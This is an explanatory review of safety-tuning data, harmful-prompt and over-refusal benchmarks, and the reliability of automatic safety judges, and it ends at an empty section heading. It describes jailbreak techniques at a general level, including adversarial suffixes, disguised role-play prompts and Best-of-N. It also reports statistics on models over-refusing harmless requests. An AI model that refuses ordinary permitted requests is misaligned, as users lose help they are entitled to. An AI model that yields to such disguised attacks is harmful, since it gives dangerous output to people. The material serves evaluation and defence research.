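# Safety-tuning datasets and harmful-prompt benchmarks for reasoning and vision-language models

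## What is safety tuning, and what data does it need?

Safety tuning is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It uses harmful prompts (requests that a model should not fulfil as asked), answers to those prompts, and often labels marking which of two answers is better. Developers use similar text to test the model afterwards. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) pointed out that the companies with the strongest models have mostly not released their safety training data, even when they released the models. Public knowledge of safety tuning therefore comes largely from open datasets and fairly small models.

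### From pretrained model to assistant

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. It gains knowledge and fluency, but it doesn't learn to answer questions consistently or to treat a request for burglary tips differently from a request for a recipe. Developers add those behaviors in post-training, a series of much shorter stages.

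Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, makes a convenient example, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data for every stage. The smaller model has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. It read about 6 trillion tokens before post-training began, and its reasoning version then went through three stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Of the 2,268,468 examples, 89,642 (about 4%) came from three safety collections called CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak.
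- **Preference training** uses preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used here, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It works straight from the pairs, without the separate reward model of older methods, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. The same three collections supplied 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts, about 6%.
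- **Reinforcement learning (RL)** lets the model write its own answers and rewards the ones that score well. The 104,869 prompts covered mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat. None came from a safety collection.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured the 7B model after each training stage on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful prompts. The pretrained model gave unsafe final answers to 39.0% of the prompts. For the reasoning version, the rate was 8.9% after SFT and 7.6% after RL. For a version that answers without first reasoning, it was 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% by the end of training. Nearly all of the drop came during SFT, the stage with most of the safety examples. However, SFT changes much besides safety, so these figures do not isolate the effect of those examples.

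DPO raised the unsafe rate in both versions, possibly because of the labels. For the reasoning version, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a far smaller one, so the label reflects which model was more capable, regardless of which answer was safer. The rates alone are not enough to confirm this explanation.

Other developers include safety in the RL stage. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI reward for GPT-5 that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however useful it is. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, and so receive 0.2, while a refusal that points to a legitimate alternative might receive 0.6.

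### What supervised fine-tuning optimises

SFT is the stage that most open safety collections serve, and its objective is short. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, define it as an average penalty, which can be written out as

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} -\log p_\theta\big(y_k \,\big|\, x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the dataset's answer to it, which is $|y|$ tokens long. The token at position $k$ is $y_k$, and the tokens before it are $y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}$. The model has parameters $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability it assigns to the correct next token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The negative logarithm turns that probability into a penalty, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The inner sum adds up the penalties over one answer,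 and the outer sum and the division by $N$ average these totals over the $N$ examples in the training set $D$, which combines general examples with harmful prompts and their refusals. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower this average.

The formula has no term for harm, so safety enters only through the choice of examples. The loss is equally low whether the model has learned to respond to the danger in a request or to a few alarming words. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models then refused over 90% of harmful prompts, but all three also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. One of these harmless prompts asks how to eliminate jobs at a company, and its harmful counterpart asks about "terminating" people the user dislikes. The two prompts scored as similar on a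 measure of how much a training step on one prompt changes the model's prediction for another, so training the model to refuse the harmful one also made it more likely to refuse the harmless one.

Developers can use training data to counter over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes training with separate loss terms for harmful and benign examples and a weight to balance them. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a training set that pairs harmful prompts with refusals, and pairs both ordinary prompts and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones with helpful answers.

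### One request, five forms

Suppose somebody asks a model for the notes from a stranger's therapy sessions. This request is mild by the standards of safety datasets, and it can appear in them in several forms.

**A test prompt** comes without an answer. "Show me what my neighbour tells her therapist" is a direct request, meaning a harmful prompt stated plainly. *CARES* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, has a category for patient privacy, with an example from a person who can still get into an ex-spouse's online patient portal. WildJailbreak contains an adversarial prompt on the same theme, meaning a harmful prompt disguised to get past a model's refusals. It describes an invented memory-recovery project, claims that a woman named Jane Smith has consented, and asks the model to fill in six months of her therapy sessions. A benign look-alike would be a patient asking how to get a copy of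 their own notes. Models sometimes refuse harmless questions like this. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that the GPT-4 of the time fully refused 52% of harmless questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

A harmful prompt becomes an SFT example when it is paired with a refusal. For WildJailbreak, GPT-4 wrote the direct requests, and GPT-3.5 wrote refusals that explain the problem and suggest something else. WildJailbreak reuses each refusal for the adversarial version of the same request, so the model learns to give the same answer whether or not the request is disguised.

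A **preference pair** contains two answers to the prompt. One is a refusal that mentions patients can ask for their own records, and the other invents details of Jane Smith's sessions. A label marks the refusal as better. The pair therefore includes an answer to avoid as well as one to imitate, while an SFT example has only the one to imitate.

An example **with a reasoning trace** suits a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long line of thought before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the best-known early models of this kind. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) find no obvious structural difference between reasoning models and ordinary chat models. They differ because of their training, which uses either long traces written by other systems or reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards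 correct results.

A safety example for a reasoning model must include the reasoning as well as the answer. Yuan and colleagues add the written safety policy to the prompt, have a reasoning model consult it, and record the model's reasoning, called a trace, and its answer. A second model with access to the policy acts as a judge and discards examples with unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompts and train on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided. In a trace for the therapy request, the model might note that the records belong to somebody else and that it cannot check the claimed consent. A different, stronger model, called a teacher, can also write the traces. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies smaller models trained on a teacher's traces and answers.

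A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. The text of a request can look harmless when the harm lies in the image, or in the image and text together. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a counsellor's open notebook and write "type this out for me". Safety examples for these models therefore contain an image, a prompt and an answer, sometimes with reasoning before the answer. *SafeCoT* (2025) obtained such reasoning by asking a vision-language model for a very brief explanation of why an image and a question might, for instance, violate somebody's privacy. Some vision-language models are also reasoning models, and Wang and colleagues report that developers train them in much the same way as text-only reasoning models.

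### Two error rates

A safety-tuned model can fail in two directions, and each has its own measure:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer}}{\text{all harmful prompts tested}}$$

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless prompts that the model refuses}}{\text{all harmless prompts tested}}$$

Lower is better for both. A person, or more often a judge model, decides what counts as harmful or as a refusal. A reasoning model's trace can contain harmful content that the final answer leaves out, so Latif and colleagues score the two separately.

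The attack success rate (ASR) is easy to game. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tests models on both SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 harmful prompts, and the safe part of XSTest, which has 250 harmless ones. Three imaginary models would score as follows.

| Model | Harmful answers (of 100) | Wrong refusals (of 250) | ASR | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 250 | 0% | 100% |
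| Answers everything | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Makes some mistakes both ways | 4 | 20 | 4% | 8% |

Ranked by ASR alone, the first model wins. Röttger and colleagues call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless".

Safety tuning can make a model refuse harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on adversarial prompts that had sometimes succeeded against it, paired with its own safe answers. The attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak's test prompts fell from 20.1% to about 1%. But refusals of harmless prompts that looked like attacks rose from 14–22% to 90–94%, and the model refused about half of plain harmless prompts. Adding an equal number of attack-like harmless prompts with helpful answers to the training data lowered refusals of such prompts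 to 52–72%, but ASR rose to 3–7%.

The over-refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used to measure it. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, led to refusals of fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. A low rate on everyday tasks is thus weak evidence that a model can handle harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

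The two rates don't cover everything a model can do. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark with 80,000 prompts that test for over-refusal and 600 toxic prompts as a check, calls refusal "a false binary". A model can give general information and leave out the dangerous detail. Yuan and colleagues train models to do this, using three kinds of response: a direct answer, a limited safe answer, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Because a limited answer to a harmful prompt also lowers ASR, a low ASR does not mean that the model refused.

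### Training material and test material

Prompt collections can be used to train models or evaluate them, and most open ones were originally built for evaluation. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets on safety published up to December 2024. Researchers built 112 of them purely for evaluation and only 6 to supply good answers for training.

Many collections are now used for both training and testing. WildJailbreak has 262,000 training pairs and a separate test set. XSTest began as a test, but Lu and colleagues trained on its 250 safe prompts and also list it among their over-refusal benchmarks, so their XSTest result is hard to treat as evidence of how a model handles new prompts. Collections with different names may also contain the same requests, since 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 in the *SafetyPrompts* review took some or all of their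 material from older ones.

Developers try to keep training and test data separate. Ettinger and colleagues searched their post-training data for runs of eight words or symbols that also occur in the test sets, and removed examples that matched at least half of a test item. This catches copied text but misses the same request in different wording.

A perfect score on a safety benchmark is limited evidence that a model is safe. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would still have about a one in twenty chance of giving no harmful answers to the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). This calculation also assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test prompts, but people who want something harmful may ask for it differently.

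The central question is how well a good score on known prompts predicts a model's behavior on new ones. A model that refuses the Jane Smith prompt may have learned that therapy notes are private, or it may equally have learned to apologize when a long prompt describes an invented research project. Its score would be the same either way, and the difference would show only on a request unlike those in its training data.

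## Which harmful-prompt benchmarks are in use, and how do they differ?

Most public tests of refusal draw on a small group of prompt sets published in 2023 and 2024. The sets were built for different purposes, but results tables don't show this difference because each set produces a single percentage. Some are meant to find out which requests a model fails to refuse. Others are meant to compare methods of attacking models, which requires requests that models already refuse, so a low attack success rate (ASR) on their plain prompts is almost guaranteed.

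### Prompts for comparing attacks

Most of the other benchmarks descend from AdvBench. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built it for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to measure an automated attack that adds a computer-generated string of text to a harmful prompt. AdvBench has two parts. The first is a set of 500 "harmful strings", which the attack must make a model reproduce word for word. The second is a set of "harmful behaviors", which are instructions such as a request for a tutorial on identity theft. The attack succeeds on a behavior if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. The paper describes 500 behaviors, but the version in circulation has 520. AdvBench scores in later papers usually cover only the behaviors.

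A language model wrote most of the 520 prompts in AdvBench. The researchers wrote 50 behaviors, showed five at a time to an uncensored chat model, and had it produce ten more in each round. The prompts cover themes such as cybercrime, threats, discrimination and misinformation, without a fixed list of categories. They are also repetitive. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions.

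Zou and colleagues noted that most safety-tuned models would refuse this content if asked for it directly. In their baseline test without any attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of 388 test behaviors and GPT-4 with 8.0%, while Claude 1, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM-2 complied with none. A near-zero ASR on plain AdvBench prompts was therefore already normal for commercial models in mid-2023.

In the same year, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference held the Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC), a competition with a track for red teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful output to find a model's weaknesses. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a project that built safety training data for reasoning models, lists the TDC prompts among its human-written sources. The prompts matter today mainly as material for later benchmarks.

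*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides a common setup for evaluating automated attacks. The researchers found at least nine different setups in earlier work, which made the published success rates impossible to compare. They used their own to run 18 attacks against 33 models and defences. To decide what counts as harmful, they had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Several of them then wrote 510 behaviors by hand, in seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and general harm.

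The behaviors also come in four forms. The 200 standard behaviors are self-contained direct requests, modelled on AdvBench and the TDC set. The 100 contextual behaviors add a passage of text that the request refers to. One includes a first-time voter's profile, with her job, hobbies and favorite causes, and a request for a personal email to convince her that a political party stuffed ballot boxes. The 100 copyright behaviors are requests for protected text. An answer to one of these counts as harmful only if it contains that text, which a program checks by comparing the answer with stored digital fingerprints. The 110 multimodal behaviors combine a request with an image, such as a photograph of a lock and a question about the tools needed to get past it quickly.

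HarmBench includes contextual behaviors because a search engine can answer many of the standard ones. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen behaviors from each of several sets, and found them for half of the AdvBench sample but none of the sample of HarmBench's contextual behaviors. The attacks also succeeded considerably more often on contextual behaviors. A paper that tests only the 200 standard behaviors therefore omits requests that are harder to refuse and more useful to someone with bad intentions.

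Mazeika and colleagues also removed or changed requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as requests for encryption code, which both security engineers and ransomware makers use. This keeps the scoring simple, but HarmBench therefore gives little information about how a model handles ambiguous requests.

Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from six model families. They found no link between size and resistance to attack within families, but large differences in resistance between them. They concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size.

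Souly and colleagues created StrongREJECT because they thought reported attack results were exaggerated. When they tried to reproduce a claimed success against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, the answers were too vague to be useful. Many existing prompts made it easy to overestimate an attack's success because they were vague, impossible to answer, or not really forbidden. One older set, for example, includes a request for ideas for using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered it.

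StrongREJECT contains 313 prompts for specific information that a grader can check, with at least 50 in each of six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that other researchers can publish model answers without giving away anything dangerous. They kept only prompts that the leading developers' models refused at the time, so those models started with an attack success rate (ASR) near zero. This makes the benchmark useful for measuring how far an attack raises that rate.

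*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), the last of the attack-oriented sets, addresses reproducibility. Researchers had often kept their jailbreaks, or adversarial prompts, private. *JailbreakBench* provides a public archive of these prompts and the answers they produced, so that anyone can rerun a published attack or test a new defence against it. The archive starts from 100 distinct, direct requests that a model could fulfil in text, with ten in each of ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies.

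### Prompts for checking models

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) is meant as a quick first check for critical failures, using requests that almost any model should refuse in almost any setting. It has 100 direct requests across five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal and highly regulated items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. Each area has ten questions and ten commands. One of the researchers drafted the prompts, the others edited them, and at least three people checked each one.

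In 2023 this test was enough to separate models, because many of the open models had no safeguards at all. Among 15 models running without a system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before the conversation), Claude 2.1 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave no unsafe answers, while Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 49% of the prompts and Dolly v2 to 69%.

The requests in SimpleSafetyTests are so blatant that a failure is much more informative than a pass. Vidgen and colleagues, who created the benchmark, warn that a pass is weak evidence and add that real users may seldom write such prompts.

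SORRY-Bench (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is designed to cover topics evenly, with exactly ten prompts for each of 44 topics, 440 in total. The researchers sorted the prompts of ten earlier datasets into a common list of topics and found that fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes each appeared about three times as often as self-harm. A model could therefore do badly on self-harm and still get a good average. To draw up the 44 topics, they had GPT-4 assign the old prompts to topics, and four of the researchers reviewed the prompts that didn't fit, adding or splitting topics until they all agreed that the list was complete.

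Xie and colleagues also looked at wording. Every AdvBench prompt is a command, although earlier studies had found that models can respond differently to the same request phrased as a question. They wrote all 440 of their base prompts as commands and then produced 20 variants of each, for another 8,800 prompts. Some variants reflect what ordinary users do, such as asking a question, misspelling words, using slang or writing in French. Others are attempts to get past refusals through persuasion or simple ciphers. Results for the base prompts and the variants should be kept separate because only the base prompts are all direct requests.

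Developers disagree about whether models should answer requests on some of the 44 topics. For example, of the more than 50 models compared, only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice. Xie and colleagues intend users of the benchmark to leave out topics that the users consider acceptable. Otherwise, a model gets a worse score for answering a legal question, such as one about a lease. The unsafe rates that Latif and colleagues measured on SORRY-Bench for the Olmo 3 models may therefore include answers that many developers would allow.

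ALERT is by far the largest of the harmful-prompt sets, with about 45,000 prompts in six broad categories and 32 narrower ones. Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *ALERT*, built most of it automatically, in four steps:

1. They took the opening message of each conversation in a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers.
2. Many of these messages were harmless ("I need a new workout routine"), so they used keyword lists and language models to discard those and to assign the rest to categories. About 10,000 prompts remained.
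3. They filled thin categories from templates, such as a request for some kind of personal information about some person, and had a language model paraphrase the results. This brought the number of direct requests to about 15,000.
4. They applied four standard disguises to the direct requests, which gave about 30,000 adversarial prompts.

The split between direct and adversarial prompts varies slightly between papers. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024) tests safety-tuned models on ALERT, using 14,000 direct and 31,000 adversarial prompts.

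Size does not bring balance. ALERT's overall safety score is

$$S = \sum_{c} \frac{|P_c|}{|P|}\, S_c$$

where $S_c$ is the share of safe answers in category $c$, $|P_c|$ is the number of prompts in that category, and $|P|$ is the number of prompts overall. A category thus counts in proportion to its size. Suppose that a model answers safely 99% of the time in a category of 1,000 prompts and 50% of the time in a category of 100. Its score over both is 94.5%, although it fails half of the prompts in one of them. SORRY-Bench, with ten prompts per topic, would weight the two equally and give 74.5%. Tedeschi and colleagues do report scores by category, and these are more useful than the total. They show, for instance, that even models with a good reputation for safety, GPT-4 among them, had weaknesses on questions about cannabis. Whether that is a fault depends on the law where the user lives.

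### Harmless prompts that look harmful

XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote them by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "coke" for the drink, or a figure of speech, such as "killing time". Others have a harmless target, as in killing weeds, or a harmless setting, such as a video game. The remaining types cover definitions, historical events, the privacy of public or fictional figures, and nonsensical discrimination, such as why white grapes should not have children.

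Each question also has a harmful counterpart that differs by as few words as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". There are only 200 counterparts because some are shared by two harmless questions. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will treat both prompts alike, which shows up when its responses are compared.

The 2023 results fit that explanation. With its original system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless questions outright. It refused 96% of the questions with a harmless setting, such as how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. Without the system prompt, its overall rate fell to 14%. The system prompt therefore accounted for more than half of the outright refusals, which makes over-refusal rates hard to compare between papers that use different system prompts.

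JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests that match its harmful ones only by topic. One harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its harmless partner asks for a description of businesses that have misused donations. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline and that developers might disagree about them. Refusing one of these requests is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than refusing a clearly harmless question in XSTest.

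OR-Bench is far larger, with 80,000 automatically generated prompts. Researchers can use it to study over-refusal topic by topic, which is hard with only 25 questions per type. But nobody can check that many prompts as carefully as Röttger and colleagues checked 250, so some refusals that count as errors may be reasonable.

### The sets compared

| Set | Built to | Size | Categories | Where the prompts came from | Form |
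|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | Measure an automated attack | 500 strings, 520 instructions | No fixed list | Uncensored language model, following researchers' examples | Direct |
| HarmBench (2024) | Compare attacks and defences | 400 text, 110 with images | 7 | Researchers | Direct, some with added text or an image |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | Measure how useful an attack's results are | 313 | 6 | 221 new, 92 from older sets | Direct |
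| JailbreakBench (2024) | Make attack results reproducible | 100 harmful, 100 harmless | 10 | Harmful: 55 new, 45 from older sets | Direct, plus an archive of adversarial prompts |
| SimpleSafetyTests (2023) | Catch critical failures | 100 | 5 | Researchers | Direct |
| SORRY-Bench (2024) | Compare refusals topic by topic | 440, plus 8,800 variants | 44 | Older sets, mostly reworked, and new prompts | Direct, plus reworded, translated and encoded variants |
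| ALERT (2024) | Score safety by category at scale | About 45,000 | 6 broad, 32 narrow | Crowdworkers, templates, language models | One third direct, two thirds adversarial |
| XSTest (2023) | Detect over-refusal | 250 harmless, 200 harmful | 10 types of resemblance | Researchers | Direct |
| OR-Bench (2024) | Detect over-refusal at scale | 80,000 harmless, 600 toxic | 10 | Automatic generation | Direct |

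### Shared ancestry

Several of the harmful-prompt sets draw on one another. StrongREJECT contains 25 prompts from AdvBench, and JailbreakBench contains 18. Another 27 prompts in JailbreakBench come from the TDC set or HarmBench. HarmBench's standard behaviors are themselves modeled on AdvBench and TDC. SORRY-Bench draws on AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SimpleSafetyTests, among others. ALERT is mostly separate because it is based on Anthropic's conversations.

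This matters less the more a benchmark has rewritten its prompts. Only 26 of SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts are identical to older ones, and 70% of StrongREJECT's are new. Even so, AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench all reflect the same researchers' ideas about what a harmful request looks like, so good results on all three are not three separate confirmations that a model is safe.

The overlap becomes a bigger problem when benchmarks are used as training data. For STAR-1, Wang, Tu and colleagues gathered 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 sources, including HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, TDC and ALERT. They removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961 prompts (about 8%), and selected 1,000 training examples from these. They then tested the resulting models on benchmarks including StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. More than a quarter of JailbreakBench's harmful prompts come from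 TDC or HarmBench, which were both in the training pool, so some test prompts could have ended up in the training data unless the researchers removed them.

To prevent this, Mazeika and colleagues split HarmBench into 100 behaviors for development and 410 for testing, and they forbid tuning an attack or defence on the test behaviors or on requests with the same meaning. Following this rule requires knowing where the training prompts came from, which is difficult when a collection has 18 sources that borrow from each other.

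### Saturation and present use

A benchmark is saturated when most models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Several of these sets are now saturated for current models when the requests are direct. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) tested the original prompts on ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and found an average ASR of 3.86% on AdvBench, 3.54% on StrongREJECT and 10.55% on HarmBench. At such rates, chance plays a large part in any ranking. For example, a difference between three and five harmful answers to JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts is very weak evidence that one model is safer.

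The figures are low partly because Zou et al. and Souly et al. deliberately collected requests that good models refused, which left little room for improvement on the plain prompts. The sets can still serve their original purpose as a starting point for attacks.

They can also still detect a model with weak safety training. Wang, Tu and colleagues compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models of the same sizes, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. For sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the ordinary models gave safe answers to 92–99% of StrongREJECT prompts and 95–97% of JailbreakBench prompts. For the reasoning models, the ranges were only 18–68% and 19–52%. A score of 97% may not show which of two well-trained models is safer, but the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's 37% on JailbreakBench clearly indicates weak safety training. Disguised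 prompts are harder even for the ordinary models, which gave safe answers to only 57–73% of WildJailbreak's adversarial test prompts.

These benchmarks appear mainly in research papers and much less in developers' model releases. Golchin and Wetter counted more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or one of their main descendants. Röttger and colleagues' *SafetyPrompts* review covered the release documents of 29 leading models as of July 2024. Only 16 of the releases reported any numerical safety results, and 13 reported results on at least one open safety dataset. The most common were TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods (8 releases), and BBQ, which tests for social bias (6 releases). Anthropic's red-teaming conversations and two older tests of toxic text completion tied for third. None of the sets in the table above was among these five, although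 Anthropic did report XSTest results for Claude 3.5.

That survey predates every current frontier model, so it describes past practice. Developers already relied heavily on private tests. Of the 16 releases with numerical results, 11 were evaluated on the developer's own undisclosed data, and three of those (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) were evaluated on nothing else.

Prompts in a private test set cannot leak into somebody else's training data, but the developer both chooses the questions and reports the score. MLCommons, an industry consortium, addresses this problem with AILuminate, a safety benchmark with unpublished prompts that an outside body controls, so developers cannot train on the exact questions. Independent researchers cannot examine the prompts either, whereas Souly and colleagues could read AdvBench's 520 public prompts and found that 24 of them were requests for a bomb.

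## How is an answer scored as safe, and how far can the score be trusted?

A benchmark's safety score depends on the judge that labels the answers as well as on the prompts. Human labels are the most trustworthy, but a single study can produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually use an automatic judge and compare a sample of its labels with human ones.

Judges also differ in what they count as harmful. Suppose a model responds to a request for spying software with code that doesn't run. Mazeika and colleagues count this as harmful because the model clearly tried to comply, and they want to measure willingness separately from skill. Souly and colleagues measure how useful an answer would be to an attacker, so broken code should score lower than working code. Both definitions are reasonable, but attack success rates (ASRs) based on them are not directly comparable.

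### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counts every answer without one as harmful. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer the same score, but an answer can avoid these phrases and still be useless to an attacker. Souly and colleagues had people score 1,361 answers, most to disguised requests, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. Phrase matching overstated the harm by 0.48 on average and ranked the attacks in roughly the opposite order to the people who scored them.

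Phrase matching also misses refusals that use unexpected wording. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), which describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, the phrase search found no refusal in 6 of 218 answers to harmful prompts. When the researchers read those six, they found four refusals and only one real failure.

Moderation services, such as OpenAI's, flag text that is hateful, threatening or otherwise toxic. They don't check whether an answer fulfils the request, so they can miss politely worded instructions for a fraud. OpenAI's service missed most of the harm in the data from Souly and colleagues. Its scores were off by 0.76 on average for answers that people scored above 0.

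Trained classifiers are language models fine-tuned on labelled examples. The HarmBench classifier, based on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, predicts whether an answer carries out the request it was given. Llama Guard, a series of models from Meta, labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe according to a list of risk categories. WildGuard (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) separately labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

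The refusal label is needed to measure over-refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a refusal and a correct answer are both harmless, so a judge that only detects harm can't tell them apart. Rao and colleagues tested how well judges spot refusals among answers to XSTest. They used F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are refusals) with recall (the share of refusals that are flagged). Llama Guard 2 scored 64.1%, lower than a simple phrase list at 71.0%, while WildGuard scored 92.8% and GPT-4 98.1%.

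The fourth kind of judge is a general-purpose language model with written scoring instructions, called a rubric. The StrongREJECT rubric asks the model whether the answer is a refusal, and how specific and convincing it is. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The other two ratings run from 1 to 5 and are then rescaled to between 0 and 1. An answer that is not a refusal and gets 4 for being specific (0.75) and 2 for being convincing (0.25) therefore scores 0.5. An average StrongREJECT score is not an ASR: an average of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the answers were fully harmful or that all of them were slightly harmful.

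### How often judges agree with people

In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared four judges on the output of reasoning models. They gave 60 StrongREJECT prompts to six models, labelled the 360 responses by hand as safe, unsafe or unsure, and dropped the 88 unsure ones, leaving 272. The table shows their results next to those of Souly and colleagues, who mostly tested ordinary chat models.

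| Judge | Accuracy on 272 responses (Jiang and colleagues) | F1 on the same responses | Average distance from human score, 0 to 1 (Souly and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 70.2% | 59.3% | 0.580 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 80.5% | 78.2% | 0.197 |
| HarmBench classifier | 80.9% | 74.8% | 0.090 |
| Llama Guard | 88.2% | 86.1% | Not tested |
| StrongREJECT rubric | Not tested | Not tested | 0.077 |

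The moderation service and the HarmBench classifier differ in accuracy by only one response. Llama Guard's lead of 20 responses is more solid, but it still got 32 of the 272 wrong. Its accuracy on all 360 would probably have been lower, because responses that people found hard to label are likely to be hard for a judge too.

The HarmBench classifier did better on chat models in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026). It was 88.3% accurate on 400 human-labelled answers, compared with 89.5% for the StrongREJECT rubric. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the best of the six judges at 92.3%. The same research team produced JADES and this set of answers, which may favour JADES, but JADES also came first on a second set from another team.

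That second set shows why accuracy alone can mislead. It has 330 answers, none of them an outright refusal, and people labelled 73 as harmful, so a judge that called every answer safe would be 78% accurate. The JailbreakBench judge, which asks a language model for a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Mu points out that every such false alarm raises the reported ASR.

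*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The study ran five attack methods, including plain repeated requests, against four open models and collected 6,642 human labels. People rated only 1,437 of the answers as harmful.

However, the researchers labelled only answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are the easiest to score. The result therefore shows that judges are poor at deciding contested cases, but they could still be about 90% accurate on a normal mixture of answers.

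Contested cases matter most when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one such attack, tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and succeeds if the judge flags any of the answers as harmful, so a false alarm becomes likely. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. A benchmark that takes one answer to each direct request is much less exposed to this problem.

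### Wording and subject

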